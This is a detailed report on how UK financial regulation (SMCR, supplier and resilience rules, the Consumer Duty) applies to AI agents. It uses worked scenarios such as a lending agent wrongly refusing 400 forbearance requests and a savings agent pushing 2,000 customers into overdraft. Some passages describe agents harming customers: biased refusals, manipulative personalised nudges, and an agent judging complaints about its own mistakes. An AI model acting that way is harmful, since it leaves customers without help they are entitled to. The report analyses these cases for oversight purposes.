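Suppose a large consumer lender uses an agent to handle requests for forbearance, which is help for borrowers who cannot keep up with their payments, such as lower payments for a few months. The agent can grant or refuse a request on its own. At 6 pm on a Friday, the lender switches it to a new version of the underlying model, which treats the uneven pay of people on zero-hours contracts as missing evidence and refuses their requests. On a normal weekend the agent receives 500 requests and refuses 50. This time it refuses 450, and nobody notices until 8 am on Monday. By then, some of the 400 people wrongly refused have skipped the rent to make a loan payment or borrowed elsewhere on worse terms.

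The FCA would first consider whether the lender broke a rule. The lender probably did, because the FCA's consumer credit rules require lenders to treat customers in payment difficulties with forbearance and due consideration, with no exception for decisions made by software.

Next the FCA would read the statements of responsibilities. The lending director is the obvious candidate, because the agent was doing the work of the director's department. But the Act covers anyone responsible for managing any of the activities in which the breach occurred, and several people had a part in this breach.

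| Senior manager | Part in the refusals | Evidence of reasonable steps | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending director | Let the agent refuse requests without a person | A dated decision giving the reasons and limits, and regular reviews of refused cases | Monthly reports that covered speed and cost but not wrongful refusals |
| Chief operations officer | Ran the process that released the new model | Test results for the new version, and a way back to the old one | A release late on a Friday with nobody on call |
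| Chief risk officer | Ran the team that checked the original model | A record of the model's weak points and of when to test it again | Approval of the first version and no interest in later ones |
| Chief executive | Divided the work among the other three | A clear split of duties, and questions asked when warnings came | Complaints about the agent that nobody followed up |

Most of the useful evidence dates from before the weekend. A long file that the lender compiles afterwards does not show that its managers acted properly beforehand. The FCA would want to see what each manager knew, what they asked, and what changed as a result. If the lending director had asked in March how the agent treated people with irregular incomes, received a sensible answer backed by tests, and arranged for somebody to check again after each update, they might well have a good defence even though the agent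 failed.

An investigator would also look for simple precautions that the lender had missed. The lender could have let the agent grant forbearance alone but sent every refusal to a person. That would mean reviewing 50 cases on a normal weekend, a manageable number, and on this weekend the 400 borrowers would have waited until Monday for an answer instead of being wrongly refused. The lender could also have set an alarm on the refusal rate. Requests came in at about eight an hour (500 over 62 hours), so an alarm that checked the rate after every 20 requests would have gone off at about 8.30 pm on Friday, with roughly 16 people wrongly refused. The alarm would have helped only if somebody on duty could switch the agent off.

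The managers' duties continue after they discover the problem. They have to stop the refusals, contact the 400 borrowers, reverse any charges and damage to credit records, and tell the FCA if the regulator would reasonably expect to know. A director who learned of the fault on Monday morning and left the agent running until Wednesday would be in a much worse position than one who had failed to foresee it.

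A small lender may have no chief risk officer or chief operations officer, so its chief executive and directors would answer for more of the list. The test is still what is reasonable for a person in their position, and a firm of 30 people is not expected to have a model-testing department.

### Delegation, updates and shared agents

The conduct rule on delegation requires the delegate to be an "appropriate person". A company is a person in law, so the rule works for outsourcing, but an AI agent is not a legal person. Mills cites the Law Commission's statements that AI systems have no legal personality and that nobody can sue or prosecute them.

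The sensible legal reading is that the lending director delegated the running of the forbearance desk to a head of collections, who used an agent to do it, and delegated nothing to the agent itself. The delegation rule then applies to the choice and oversight of the head of collections, and the rule on effective control applies to the agent, so no part of the arrangement falls outside the regime. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi similarly argue in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime has never required senior managers to do everything themselves, and that it already accommodates delegation, outsourcing and complex technology.

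The comparison with a human delegate is right about the structure, but it is a poor guide to what a manager should do. Under the FCA's guidance, a manager should consider whether a delegate has the capacity, competence, knowledge, seniority and skill for the job. A manager can judge a head of collections from references, an interview and years of work, and can expect that person to speak up when something seems odd. The agent in the example also had years of good decisions behind it, but the old model had made them. The agent could not be expected to report that it was refusing nine borrowers in ten unless somebody had built it to do so.

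Human delegates also share accountability. If twenty employees had refused those 400 borrowers, each would have been subject to the conduct rules, and their team leaders might have been certified staff whom the firm had to vet. When an agent makes the decisions, fewer people are involved below the senior manager, who therefore probably bears more of the responsibility.

Model updates cause a different problem, because a manager's approval applies to the version that existed at the time. According to Aveni, a compliance technology company, Sheldon Mills, then an executive director of the FCA, asked in the speech that launched his review "what does 'reasonable steps' look like when the model you rely on updates weekly". He asked the same about models with components that a firm doesn't directly control, and models that behave differently as soon as new data arrives.

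If a model changes every week, an annual review by the chief risk officer covers one version in 52. A reasonable manager would probably approve a process instead, with a fixed set of test cases that each version must pass before it deals with customers, and a named person who can reject a version. In the example, testing with a few dozen fictional borrowers on zero-hours contracts would have exposed the fault on Friday afternoon. Changes that the firm never sees are harder to deal with, and the manager may have to decide whether the agent should be doing such important work at all.

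When several managers share responsibility for an agent, gaps in oversight are likely. In the example, the lending director might have assumed that operations tested each release for fairness to borrowers, while operations tested only whether the software ran. Both could honestly say they thought the other was checking fairness. Parliament created the regime to stop senior people from using this defence.

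Making one senior manager responsible for AI would make it easier to know whom to call, but the lending director could then treat wrongful refusals as the AI manager's problem. The present arrangement avoids that but creates more boundaries between managers. Grant Thornton's *Mills Review*, a commentary on the report, advises that most if not all senior managers will have some oversight of AI, which their statements of responsibilities must set out clearly. For a shared agent, a phrase such as "oversight of AI in my area" would not be enough. The firm should record who decides what the agent may do, who accepts a new version, who watches the results, and who can shut it down at night.

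### How much guidance managers have

Mills thinks the regime works well while humans act as operators, collaborators or consultants. It becomes more complex to apply when they only approve what the AI has prepared, and is hardest to apply when they only observe, as the lender's staff did that weekend. At that level, he writes, accountability "remains clear but harder to exercise". In other words, the FCA will still know whose name is on the statement of responsibilities, but that person may have had little control over what happened. He also warns that the regulator may be unable to identify who was responsible in practice.

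Even so, Mills reports that no firm argued for changing the accountability model. This is good evidence that the industry can accept the principle, but weaker evidence that the principle works, since firms may have feared that a replacement would be stricter. It also fits the complaints about burden, because firms accept that a named person should answer for AI but want to know what that person has to do. Mills sees another advantage in personal accountability. A firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of growing quickly, but an executive is less likely to see a personal penalty that way.

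The FCA's main attempt to help before the November page was its set of examples of good and poor practice, published in October. David Rundle (2026), a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects. They do cover governance and accountability, but an example of good practice is inherently limited as guidance on reasonable steps. It describes something a firm did well, while a manager facing a fine needs to know the minimum that would have been acceptable. For example, if one lender reviews every refusal and another reviews one in ten, praise for the first doesn't establish whether the second fell short.

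No publication could settle the question completely, because the test in the Act is what was reasonable for a particular person in a particular position. The FCA could still reduce the uncertainty by publishing worked cases like the one above that state which managers it would question and which answers would satisfy it. TheCityUK, which represents financial and professional services firms, told the Mills Review that some of its members would value non-binding, scenario-based examples, while others wanted any clarification to address clearly defined problems backed by evidence. The second group's caution is reasonable, because supervisors and firms' own lawyers can easily start to treat an example as a minimum standard.

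Mills took up the matter in his third priority recommendation, which asks the FCA to consider monitoring the move to more autonomous AI and adapting its regulatory frameworks. He proposes five actions:

- Track how firms move from using AI as a tool or collaborator towards only approving or observing what it does, and where this makes accountability a bigger concern.
- Clarify how the Consumer Duty, the Senior Managers Regime and governance expectations apply, including how senior managers demonstrate reasonable steps and how accountability works across connected systems.
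- Strengthen expectations on evidence, so that firms test systems in operation as well as before launch, detect when they move outside expected bounds, and act on what they find.
- Use evidence from supervision to judge when the FCA should interpret its frameworks more explicitly or change them.
- Make the FCA's own supervision, policy and rulemaking respond faster.

He also wants the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority to support better model risk management, the process by which firms check and approve their models. He thinks all of this can happen within the existing framework, with expectations proportionate to an agent's autonomy and risk. He says better tools for checking models and less opaque future models might make the senior manager's task easier.

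The second action would help the lending director most, because it would answer the question Mills asked at the launch. His review leaves that answer to the FCA and sets no deadline, though it gives the FCA three to six months to review the regulatory perimeter. In a speech that accompanied the October examples, the FCA confirmed that it is building the review's recommendations into its current work, according to the Latham & Watkins summary on LawFuel. Until the FCA explains what it would accept, a senior manager has to decide what is reasonable and write down why before the agent makes its first decision.

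## What changes when the agent comes from an outside supplier?

The lender with the 400 wrongful refusals chose when to switch its agent to a new model. A firm that gets its agent from an outside supplier may not have that choice, and may learn of the switch only when customers complain. Either way, the firm and its senior managers remain responsible. Albu reports that the FCA's request about operational resilience also covers the firm's commercial partners.

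A firm remains answerable to the FCA when it uses an outside supplier, even if the contract makes the supplier compensate the firm. Many suppliers also cap what they will pay. In 2019 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Raphaels, a small bank, about £1.9 million because a card processor it used had failed for more than eight hours on Christmas Eve 2015, leaving over 3,000 customers unable to use their cards. The fault was the processor's, but the bank had never properly found out how the processor would cope with such a failure.

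"Commercial partners" may also include companies that the firm has no contract with. For example, a bank's supplier may rent its model from a second company, which runs it in a third company's data centre. In the speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive said that firms must properly map and govern their dependencies, particularly on model providers.

### How much firms buy in

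Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among the systems that firms rated highly material, the third-party share rose from 35% to 53% in two years. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the reported cloud and compute relationships, according to DIGIT.

These percentages need careful reading. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, notes that only about 7% of systems had the high rating and that the ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of the total. Large firms can afford to build more in-house, so a typical firm may well buy in more than 39%. The 79% counts relationships, so it gives little indication of how much work each provider does.

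As in 2024, firms understood bought-in systems less well than their own. While 77% reported deep knowledge of their in-house systems, only 24% did so for third-party ones, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts instead. That is a concern because the FCA wants firms to show that they understand an agent's autonomy and risks. TSB's former chief information officer was penalised for relying too heavily on a supplier's assurance.

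### The rules on suppliers

Three sets of rules apply to firms that use suppliers, and a fourth applies to a few of the suppliers themselves.

| Rules | Whom they cover | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing (SYSC 8) | Banks, building societies and most investment firms; largely guidance for many others, including consumer lenders | Choose and supervise the supplier carefully, keep the expertise to do so, and be able to leave without harming the service |
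| Operational resilience (SYSC 15A) | Banks, building societies, insurers, payment and e-money institutions, and larger firms of other kinds | Identify important business services, set impact tolerances, map what each service depends on, and test severe scenarios |
| Incident and third-party reporting, due to start in March 2027 | Most firms for incidents; mainly banks, insurers and larger firms for suppliers | Report serious operational incidents, and give regulators details of material supplier arrangements |
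| Critical third parties | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | Meet the regulators' rules for the services on which the financial system depends |

Insurers have separate outsourcing rules from the Prudential Regulation Authority, and payment companies have theirs in payments legislation.

A firm is outsourcing when it has another business do something it would otherwise do itself, such as when a bank pays a company to run an agent for its customers. A bank that licenses a model and builds its own agent may only be buying software, so SYSC 8 might not apply, though the general duties on risk and control still would. The strictest outsourcing duties concern critical or important functions, where a failure would seriously damage the firm's compliance, finances or continuity. For these, the firm, its auditors and the FCA must have access to the supplier's relevant data and premises, and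 the supplier must disclose anything that could materially affect its ability to do the work. A supplier may not think to disclose a model update that it sees as an improvement, so the contract should mention updates explicitly.

The operational resilience rules focus on the service the customer receives. Making a payment could be an important business service, and an agent might help deliver it. The firm's limit on disruption to that service, called an impact tolerance, is the point at which customers would suffer intolerable harm or the market's integrity would be at risk. It must include a length of time. Since March 2025, the firms covered have had to be able to stay within their tolerances, even if the disruption starts at a supplier. Most small lenders, brokers and advisers fall outside these rules, but in Albu's account, the FCA's November request about partners' resilience makes no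 such distinction.

The critical third parties regime lets regulators oversee some suppliers directly. The Treasury may designate a supplier only if it thinks that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it (Compare the Cloud, *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). The Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle from 13 July 2026. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

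No company that mainly develops AI models is on the list. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models through their clouds, but the regulators oversee only specific systemic services. A bank therefore cannot assume that anyone is overseeing the model it rents. Even when a supplier is designated, firms remain responsible for managing the risks from it.

### An update at two in the morning

Suppose a bank rents an agent to review payments that its fraud system has held. The agent asks the customer about each payment, then either releases it or passes it to an investigator. The bank holds 1,200 payments a day, averaging £900 each. The agent normally releases 720 of them (60%) and passes on the other 480.

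Suppose the supplier updates the model overnight to make it friendlier. Customers no longer have to explain how they met the person they are paying, and "I've known him for years" is now enough. The agent now releases 90% of held payments, which is 360 more a day than before. If one in ten of those extra payments is fraudulent, criminals receive another £32,400 a day.

At first, the bank might think things have improved. Customers wait less, the investigators' queue falls from 480 cases to 120, and nobody complains until the first victims notice the fraud. If the bank doesn't discover the problem until a monthly review, the fraud could total nearly £1 million by then.

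The contract could have prevented this by giving the bank notice of updates and the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so that right is only temporary. The contract should also cover changes to the instructions and filters around the model, because these can alter an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. The bank also needs a record of which version handled each case, prompt warning of faults, and the same commitments from any company whose model the supplier rents. A large bank can probably negotiate all of this. A small lender may have to accept standard terms, and if those let the supplier change the agent without notice, the lender should give the agent less to decide.

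Monitoring has to work even if the supplier doesn't tell the bank about an update. In this example, the bank could count releases in each block of 50 cases. The old version would release about 30 and the new one about 45, so an alarm set at 40 would almost certainly go off in the first block after the update. If cases arrive evenly, that block takes an hour, and the extra fraud comes to about £1,350. The old version would also set off the alarm by chance roughly once every 19 days, which seems tolerable. The bank could catch subtler changes by regularly testing the live agent on past cases with known answers.

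The alarm is of little use without a fallback. The simplest is the previous version, if the supplier can restore it quickly. Otherwise, people have to do the work. At 40 cases a day each, 12 investigators can handle the usual 480, but the bank would need 30 to handle all 1,200. With only 12, it would have 720 payments still waiting at the end of the first day, and one of them could be a customer's house deposit. The bank could borrow trained staff from other teams, or let the agent keep releasing small payments while people handle the large ones. It has to rehearse whichever option it chooses. A second supplier is a good fallback only if its agent has passed the same tests and doesn't depend on the same model.

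Firms may also apply the resilience rules in a way that misses this failure. If the bank's impact tolerance says only that no customer should wait more than 24 hours for a payment, the faulty agent meets it, because it releases payments faster than before. The rules allow other measures alongside time, so the bank could add a limit on the number or value of payments wrongly released. Its scenario tests should include an agent that keeps running but makes mistakes, as well as one that stops.

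### When somebody attacks the supplier

A criminal could cause the same failure on purpose by breaking into the supplier's systems. The criminal could then change the agent's instructions for every bank that rents it, or use the access that those banks have given it. Technology and cyber problems accounted for 98% of the operational incidents that firms reported to the FCA in one year, according to the chief executive's speech.

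In November 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority issued joint cyber resilience guidance for financial firms. The government and the financial authorities had earlier asked firms to act on the cyber risks from the most advanced AI models, with steps covering governance, vulnerabilities, third parties, protection, and response and recovery (Professional Adviser's *FCA calls on firms to plan for frontier AI cyber risks*). A bank that rents an agent has to include the supplier in all of these areas. For example, the bank's recovery plan should cover how to cut off the agent's access if the supplier is too busy dealing with an attack to respond.

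The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that increasingly sophisticated agents and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

One change is that the bank and its supplier need to agree who secures what. An AI taskforce of regulators and industry has published a Shared Responsibility Model, a baseline for dividing security work between AI suppliers and financial firms (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). In its September observations on advanced AI and cyber resilience, the FCA calls work on the environment, controls and processes that make a model's outputs useful, safe and reliable "harness engineering"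 (Regulation Tomorrow). If the bank runs those controls itself, an attacker who takes over the supplier's model still faces the bank's limits. If the supplier runs both the model and the controls, the bank needs separate limits in its own payment system.

### One model behind many firms

A bank could do all of this well and still face disruption if twenty others use the same supplier's agent. If the agent failed, they would all need the supplier's help at the same time, and those that switched to a second supplier might overload it. Mills warns that an outage, a security breach or a deterioration in one provider's model could affect every firm that relies on it at once, and that individual firms may be unable to fully mitigate this risk with their own controls.

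A major cloud outage in October 2025 affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. An AI provider might also shut down a shared service as a precaution. UK Finance, the banking trade body, points out that this could disrupt many firms just as a successful attack could.

Firms that use the same model may also act alike even when nothing has failed. A self-employed woman refused by one lender can normally try another, but if five lenders assess her with the same model, all five may refuse her. Each lender sees only its own refusal, which may look reasonable. Mills says that such similar decisions could lead to the withdrawal of services from particular groups of customers and to larger swings in markets. Research by the European Central Bank found that the same technology could expose institutions to common risks even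 when they used it for different tasks (EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026)).

The critical third parties regime could help when an AI provider's service fails. Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, confirms that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if disruption to its services would threaten stability. The Treasury Committee has said the government may need to consider designating specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). The regime looks less useful when a model refuses the same people everywhere, because a model that works as its maker intended has not obviously failed or been disrupted.

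Regulators have limited information about which firms depend on which models, which Mills also lists as a risk. The supplier details that firms must report from 2027 should help, at least for arrangements that firms consider material. Mills recommends that the authorities consider a joint plan for AI incidents that affect many firms, with agreed roles and rehearsals.

Meanwhile, a bank can ask each supplier which model it uses. If the fraud agent, the complaints agent and the fallback for both run on the same model, the bank has the same problem on a smaller scale, and it can fix that by moving one of them to a different model.

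## What does the Consumer Duty require of a firm's agent?

The Consumer Duty requires firms to look at what happens to their customers. This matters because an agent can leave customers worse off even if the bank has limited what it may do, named the senior manager responsible and negotiated a careful contract with the supplier. The Duty has applied since July 2023 to products on sale and since July 2024 to older products that are no longer sold. It also covers an agent that customers never deal with directly, such as one that checks loan applications, if its work affects retail customers.

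The Consumer Duty has no separate version for AI. In *AI and the FCA*, the FCA lists what the existing Duty requires, starting with the design of products and services.

### Principle 12 and the rules under it

Principle 12 of the FCA Handbook sets out the Duty's basic requirement, which is to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Three "cross-cutting" rules under this principle apply to everything a firm does for those customers, and more detailed rules cover four outcomes. Suppose a bank offers an agent that moves spare cash from customers' current accounts into savings.

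Under the first cross-cutting rule, the bank must act in good faith, which means dealing with customers honestly, openly and as they can reasonably expect. The bank may profit from the agent, and it doesn't have to send customers to a rival that pays more. But customers who thought the agent was working for them would have good reason to feel cheated if it put their cash into an account paying 1.5% when the bank offered an otherwise identical one at 3%.

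The bank must also avoid causing foreseeable harm. But it isn't at fault for a loss caused by a risk that is part of the product, if it reasonably believed that customers understood and accepted that risk.

Finally, the bank must enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. This is hard for an agent because people rarely state their objectives in full. A customer who asks for more interest may not think to mention that she also wants to pay her rent. Addleshaw Goddard, summarising an annex to the Mills Review, lists the data an agent needs: what it is trying to achieve and for whom, what it can see about the customer and the market, and the results of its actions. If a savings agent records only the interest earned, it has no data on whether the customer paid her rent.

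The four outcomes turn these general duties into more practical ones.

| Outcome | What the firm must do | What that means for the savings agent |
|---|---|---|
| Products and services | Design the product for an identified group of customers and test it | Decide who should not have the agent, such as people with almost nothing left before payday |
| Price and value | Keep the price reasonable for the benefits | Compare the interest customers gain with everything the agent costs them, including charges it causes |
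| Consumer understanding | Give customers information they can understand and use, in time to act on it | Explain what the agent cannot see, and warn customers before an unusual transfer |
| Consumer support | Help customers without putting unreasonable barriers in their way | Make the agent as easy to stop as it was to start |

The Consumer Duty requires a firm to do what a prudent firm would do if it offered the same product to the same sort of customers. The firm doesn't have to guarantee that every customer does well, so one customer's poor outcome does not prove a breach.

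### Fifty thousand customers and 2,000 overdrafts

Suppose 50,000 customers switch on the agent. Every Friday it uses a customer's last three months of transactions to estimate what she will spend before her next payday. It leaves that amount plus £100 in her current account and moves the rest into an easy-access savings account paying 3%. It never moves money back. In the first month, 2,000 customers go overdrawn who would otherwise have stayed in credit.

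For most of them the charge is small. The FCA banned fixed overdraft fees in 2020, so the bank charges only interest, at 39.9% a year. The average customer affected is £250 overdrawn for 12 days and pays about £2.80. Meanwhile, the bank holds £400 of her own money, which the agent moved into savings, where it earns her about 40p. The consequences are worse for the 300 customers who reach their overdraft limit and have a bill go unpaid. The company they owe adds a £12 late fee and may record a missed payment on their credit file.

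Nine hundred of the 2,000 have regular pay but had a yearly bill, such as car insurance, that didn't show up in three months of transactions. The other 1,100 have irregular incomes, and their pay came later or was lower than the agent estimated.

All of this was foreseeable, because bank staff know that people insure their cars once a year and that some people's pay varies, and the bank had the older transactions on file. A problem counts as foreseeable if a prudent bank would have thought of it, even if nobody at this bank did. The bank would also struggle to argue that customers had accepted the risk, unless it had reason to believe they knew the agent ignored yearly bills.

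The bank could have found the fault before launch by running the agent on last year's records for 5,000 customers, without moving any money. At the same rate, about 200 of them would have gone overdrawn in a month. The bank could then have compared remedies. Leaving another £400 in each current account would cost a customer £1 a month in lost interest. Letting the agent move money back from savings would cost almost nothing and would have prevented most of the overdrafts, since the average customer affected had more in savings than she owed.

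After launch, the most useful number for the bank to monitor is how many customers are overdrawn while money the agent moved is still in their savings. It should be close to zero. In this case it would have grown by about 65 a day, so a bank that checked daily could have paused the agent within three days, with roughly 200 customers affected instead of 2,000.

An average across all customers would have hidden the problem. If the other 48,000 customers each gained £1.50 in interest that month, their total gain of £72,000 would far exceed the roughly £5,600 that the 2,000 paid in overdraft interest. The Duty therefore requires firms to check whether some groups of customers fare worse than others. The agent pushed 4% of all its users into overdraft, but the rate was 22% among the 5,000 with irregular incomes and 2% among everyone else.

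A firm that finds it has caused foreseeable harm must put it right without waiting for customers to complain, and provide redress where appropriate. The bank should refund the £5,600 in interest, reimburse the £3,600 in late fees and get the credit files corrected. It might also pay £50 to each of the 300 customers whose bills went unpaid, for the trouble. That comes to £24,200, or less than 50p for each customer who uses the agent. Some cases need individual attention, such as that of a customer who took out an expensive loan to pay her rent. The bank should explain to all 2,000 what happened, and tell the other 48,000 how it is changing the agent, because their yearly bills may not have come yet.

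### Why a disclaimer is not enough

A line in the bank's app such as "the assistant can make mistakes" may not be enough to protect it. The FCA's November page asks for disclaimers, which, according to Albu, should be proportionate, clear and consistent, with safeguards behind them. The FCA addressed this request to AI providers and not expressly to authorised firms. But a bank that offers customers an agent is in much the same position, and the rules on consumer understanding would lead to a similar result anyway.

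The warning "The assistant can make mistakes" is easy to read, but a customer can't act on it because it doesn't tell her which mistakes to look for. A clearer warning would say that the agent looks at only three months of transactions and so misses yearly bills. Warnings could also be proportionate, with a brief note when the agent explains how a savings account works and a warning the customer has to answer before the agent moves most of her balance. If every message carries the same warning, people stop reading it. Disclaimers also need to be consistent with the bank's advertising, which can undermine them. The bank can't promise customers that they will never have to think about saving again and then expect them, in its terms and conditions, to check every transfer.

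Even a perfect disclaimer would not have solved the bank's problem, because the rules on product design apply separately from the rules on information. The bank would still have designed a savings agent that empties current accounts just before the car insurance is due. The warning would have been of little use to customers, who would have had to protect themselves by comparing each Friday's transfer with their future bills, the work they had given the agent. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business also can't use its terms to escape liability for failing to provide a service with reasonable care and skill.

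Disclaimers are more useful for risks that remain in a well-designed product. If an agent invests a customer's money in shares at her request, the shares may fall however good the agent is, and she needs to know that beforehand. (The bank would also have to check whether the agent was giving regulated advice.)

The bank should also find out what customers think the agent does. Suppose it asks 500 of them what happens if a large bill arrives after a transfer, and 310 wrongly say that the agent will bring the money back. The bank would do better to make the agent do this, as most customers expect, than to rewrite its explanation.

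### Who would let an AI decide?

The bank can get some idea of who might sign up from research for the Mills Review. Yonder's *AI Consumer Research* reports an April 2026 online survey of 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing tenure and internet ability. FCA researchers ran eight focus groups in London and Leeds the month before to help design the survey. Each respondent read about one of five uses of AI, in three increasingly autonomous versions, and said after each version whether they would use it if it were available now.

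| Use | AI only recommends | AI acts with permission each time | AI acts alone within preset rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| All respondents | 36% | 30% | 20% |

The often-quoted finding that one in five adults are open to AI making financial decisions for them comes from the bottom-right figure. It combines the 4% who would definitely use such a service with the 16% who probably would. Another 41% definitely would not. Among people who had used AI before, the combined share was 28%. These answers show interest but don't predict how many people would sign up, because respondents were reacting to a short description of a service most had never tried. They had also just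 read two milder versions, which may have made the last one seem more extreme.

Mills writes that demand is strongest for debt advice, pensions and investments. That fits how people use AI now, but the evidence on debt advice is limited. Of those who had sought it in the past year, 45% had used AI to help, but they were only 2% of the sample, about 100 people. When Yonder asked about AI that acts alone, insurance came first and moving money between accounts, which is what the savings agent does, came last.

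The differences between groups matter more for the Duty. Among financially vulnerable respondents, 28% would use AI that acts alone, compared with 20% overall. Yonder also divided people who use AI at least monthly by whether they trust it to admit when it doesn't know something or to avoid misleading them. Of those who trust it, 51% would let it act alone, compared with 21% of the rest. So the savings agent could attract a disproportionate number of people who have little spare cash or who are unlikely to check what it does. If the bank designs the agent for a typical account holder, the design may not suit the people most likely to use it.

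### Consent, prices and bias

According to Mills, the Duty, like the Senior Managers Regime, comes under most pressure when people only observe what the AI does. The savings agent's customers are in that position because the agent moves their money every week without asking.

The mandate, the authority a customer gives the agent, can go out of date. Suppose a customer switches on the savings agent in May, when she has a salary, and goes freelance in September. Her consent is still on file, but she gave it when the agent could predict her income. Mills warns that one-off consent may not be enough for an agent that keeps acting. The bank could ask her again when her pay pattern changes or the agent gains new powers, and let the mandate expire after a year unless she renews it. It shouldn't ask every week, or she will start tapping "yes" without reading.

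Proving that customers understand is also difficult. If the agent makes one decision a week for each of 50,000 customers, it makes 2.6 million a year, and no firm can show that customers understood each one. Grant Thornton's *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework* notes that firms may find it hard to produce evidence of understanding when agents act under broad authority. A more realistic aim is to show that customers understood the mandate. The bank can test whether a sample of customers know what the agent may do, what information it can't access and how to stop it, and can send everyone a monthly summary of what the agent did. It can also check how many customers switch the agent off after it pushes them into overdraft. If hardly any do, many of them probably don't know that the agent was the cause.

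The Duty allows firms to charge different customers different prices, but each group must still get fair value. Suppose the bank's system learns which customers never move their savings and offers them 2% instead of 3%. A customer with £5,000 loses £50 a year and gets nothing in return. Mills expects it to become harder to tell such cases from harmless personalisation. Since 2022, a stricter FCA rule has banned home and motor insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones. No such rule covers savings, so the bank would have to justify the 2% under the Duty's general fair value requirement. Grant Thornton adds that firms should review whether their prices still offer fair value when AI reduces their costs.

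An agent could also learn which prompts, defaults or obstacles work best on each customer and adjust them in real time, as in the systems Mills describes. One customer might give in when an offer is about to expire, and another when cancelling takes six screens. A bank that used this knowledge to keep people in poor products would struggle to argue that it had acted in good faith. The FCA might find this hard to detect, though, because a supervisor who tried the app would see a different version from the customer's.

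Bias can enter through data that looks neutral. The savings agent used no information about ethnicity or disability. But if irregular incomes are more common in some ethnic groups or among disabled people, those customers would have gone overdrawn more often, and the bank might also face a claim for indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. Banks seldom record their customers' ethnicity, so it is hard to check whether some ethnic groups fare worse. They may have to rely on surveys, or compare outcomes between groups they can identify, such as people with irregular pay and those with regular pay.

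The FCA's guidance treats customers as vulnerable if their personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, for example because of poor health, a bereavement, low savings or difficulty with numbers. Which?, the consumer organisation, wants the FCA to add low AI literacy to the risk factors. There is a good case for that, because a customer may be competent with money and still believe whatever a fluent assistant tells her. Debt advisers told Mills that some clients had received wrong information from general-purpose AI and were then hard to steer back to a safer course. Mills also wants firms to keep other routes open for people who can't or won't use AI. For the savings agent, that could be as simple as a phone number that reaches a person who can stop the agent and reverse a transfer.

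### Complaints and the Ombudsman

A customer can complain only if she realises something has gone wrong. Many of the 2,000 customers would see an overdraft charge and assume they had spent too much. With only £2.80 at stake, most of the others wouldn't bother to complain. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the bank's agent works.

Customers who complain start with the bank, which must investigate competently, diligently and impartially. It generally has 15 business days to answer a complaint about a payment and eight weeks for most others. A customer who is dissatisfied with the answer, or gets none in time, can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, normally within six months of the bank's final response. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, taking into account the law, the FCA's rules and guidance, and good industry practice. The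 decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it, and an award can exceed £400,000. The ombudsman can also award compensation for distress and inconvenience.

The agent's records become evidence once a customer complains. In the savings case, the bank would have to produce the customer's mandate, the agent's estimate of her spending and the reason the agent moved £400. If the bank can't, the ombudsman may well prefer her version of events. If she had used another company's agent to move the money, the bank's liability for the payment would be a separate question.

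Consumers often don't know what protection they have. Yonder asked respondents what they could do if investment advice from a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT went wrong. Only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to redress. Among people who already use AI for their finances, 41% wrongly believed they would have a right to complain or could go to the ombudsman. A customer of the bank's own agent does have these rights. A bank that makes this clear may also attract users. When asked what would make them more likely to use AI for their finances, respondents most often said clear rules protecting them if something went wrong (32%).

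AI is also changing complaints. Mills says it already helps some people write clearer ones but fills others with irrelevant legal arguments, which puts extra strain on firms and the ombudsman. He expects that customers' agents may eventually bring complaints to firms' agents, which would sort or settle them. That could be quick and convenient for a £2.80 refund, but it would be a poor way to deal with a customer who couldn't pay her rent, so the firm's agent has to be able to pass such a case to a person. The firm also has to make sure the investigation is impartial. If the model that moved the money also judges the complaint, it may repeat its original mistake and find nothing wrong.

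### Automated decisions after the 2025 Act

Data protection law gives customers separate rights over significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Until February 2026, a firm could make such decisions only if they were necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the customer's explicit consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now allows them on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, provided the firm has safeguards. It must give the customer information about the decision and let her give her view, ask for a person to intervene, and contest the result.

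Stricter conditions still apply if a significant decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A bank may use such data without meaning to, because a customer's payments can reveal it. If an agent treats regular payments to a cancer clinic as a reason to refuse a loan, the bank probably needs the customer's explicit consent or a specific legal basis.

A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the customer or affects her in a similarly serious way. Refusing a loan would normally qualify. Moving £400 into her savings account probably wouldn't, although she could argue otherwise if it left her rent unpaid. The law is harder to apply when an agent makes hundreds of small decisions that together affect the customer seriously.

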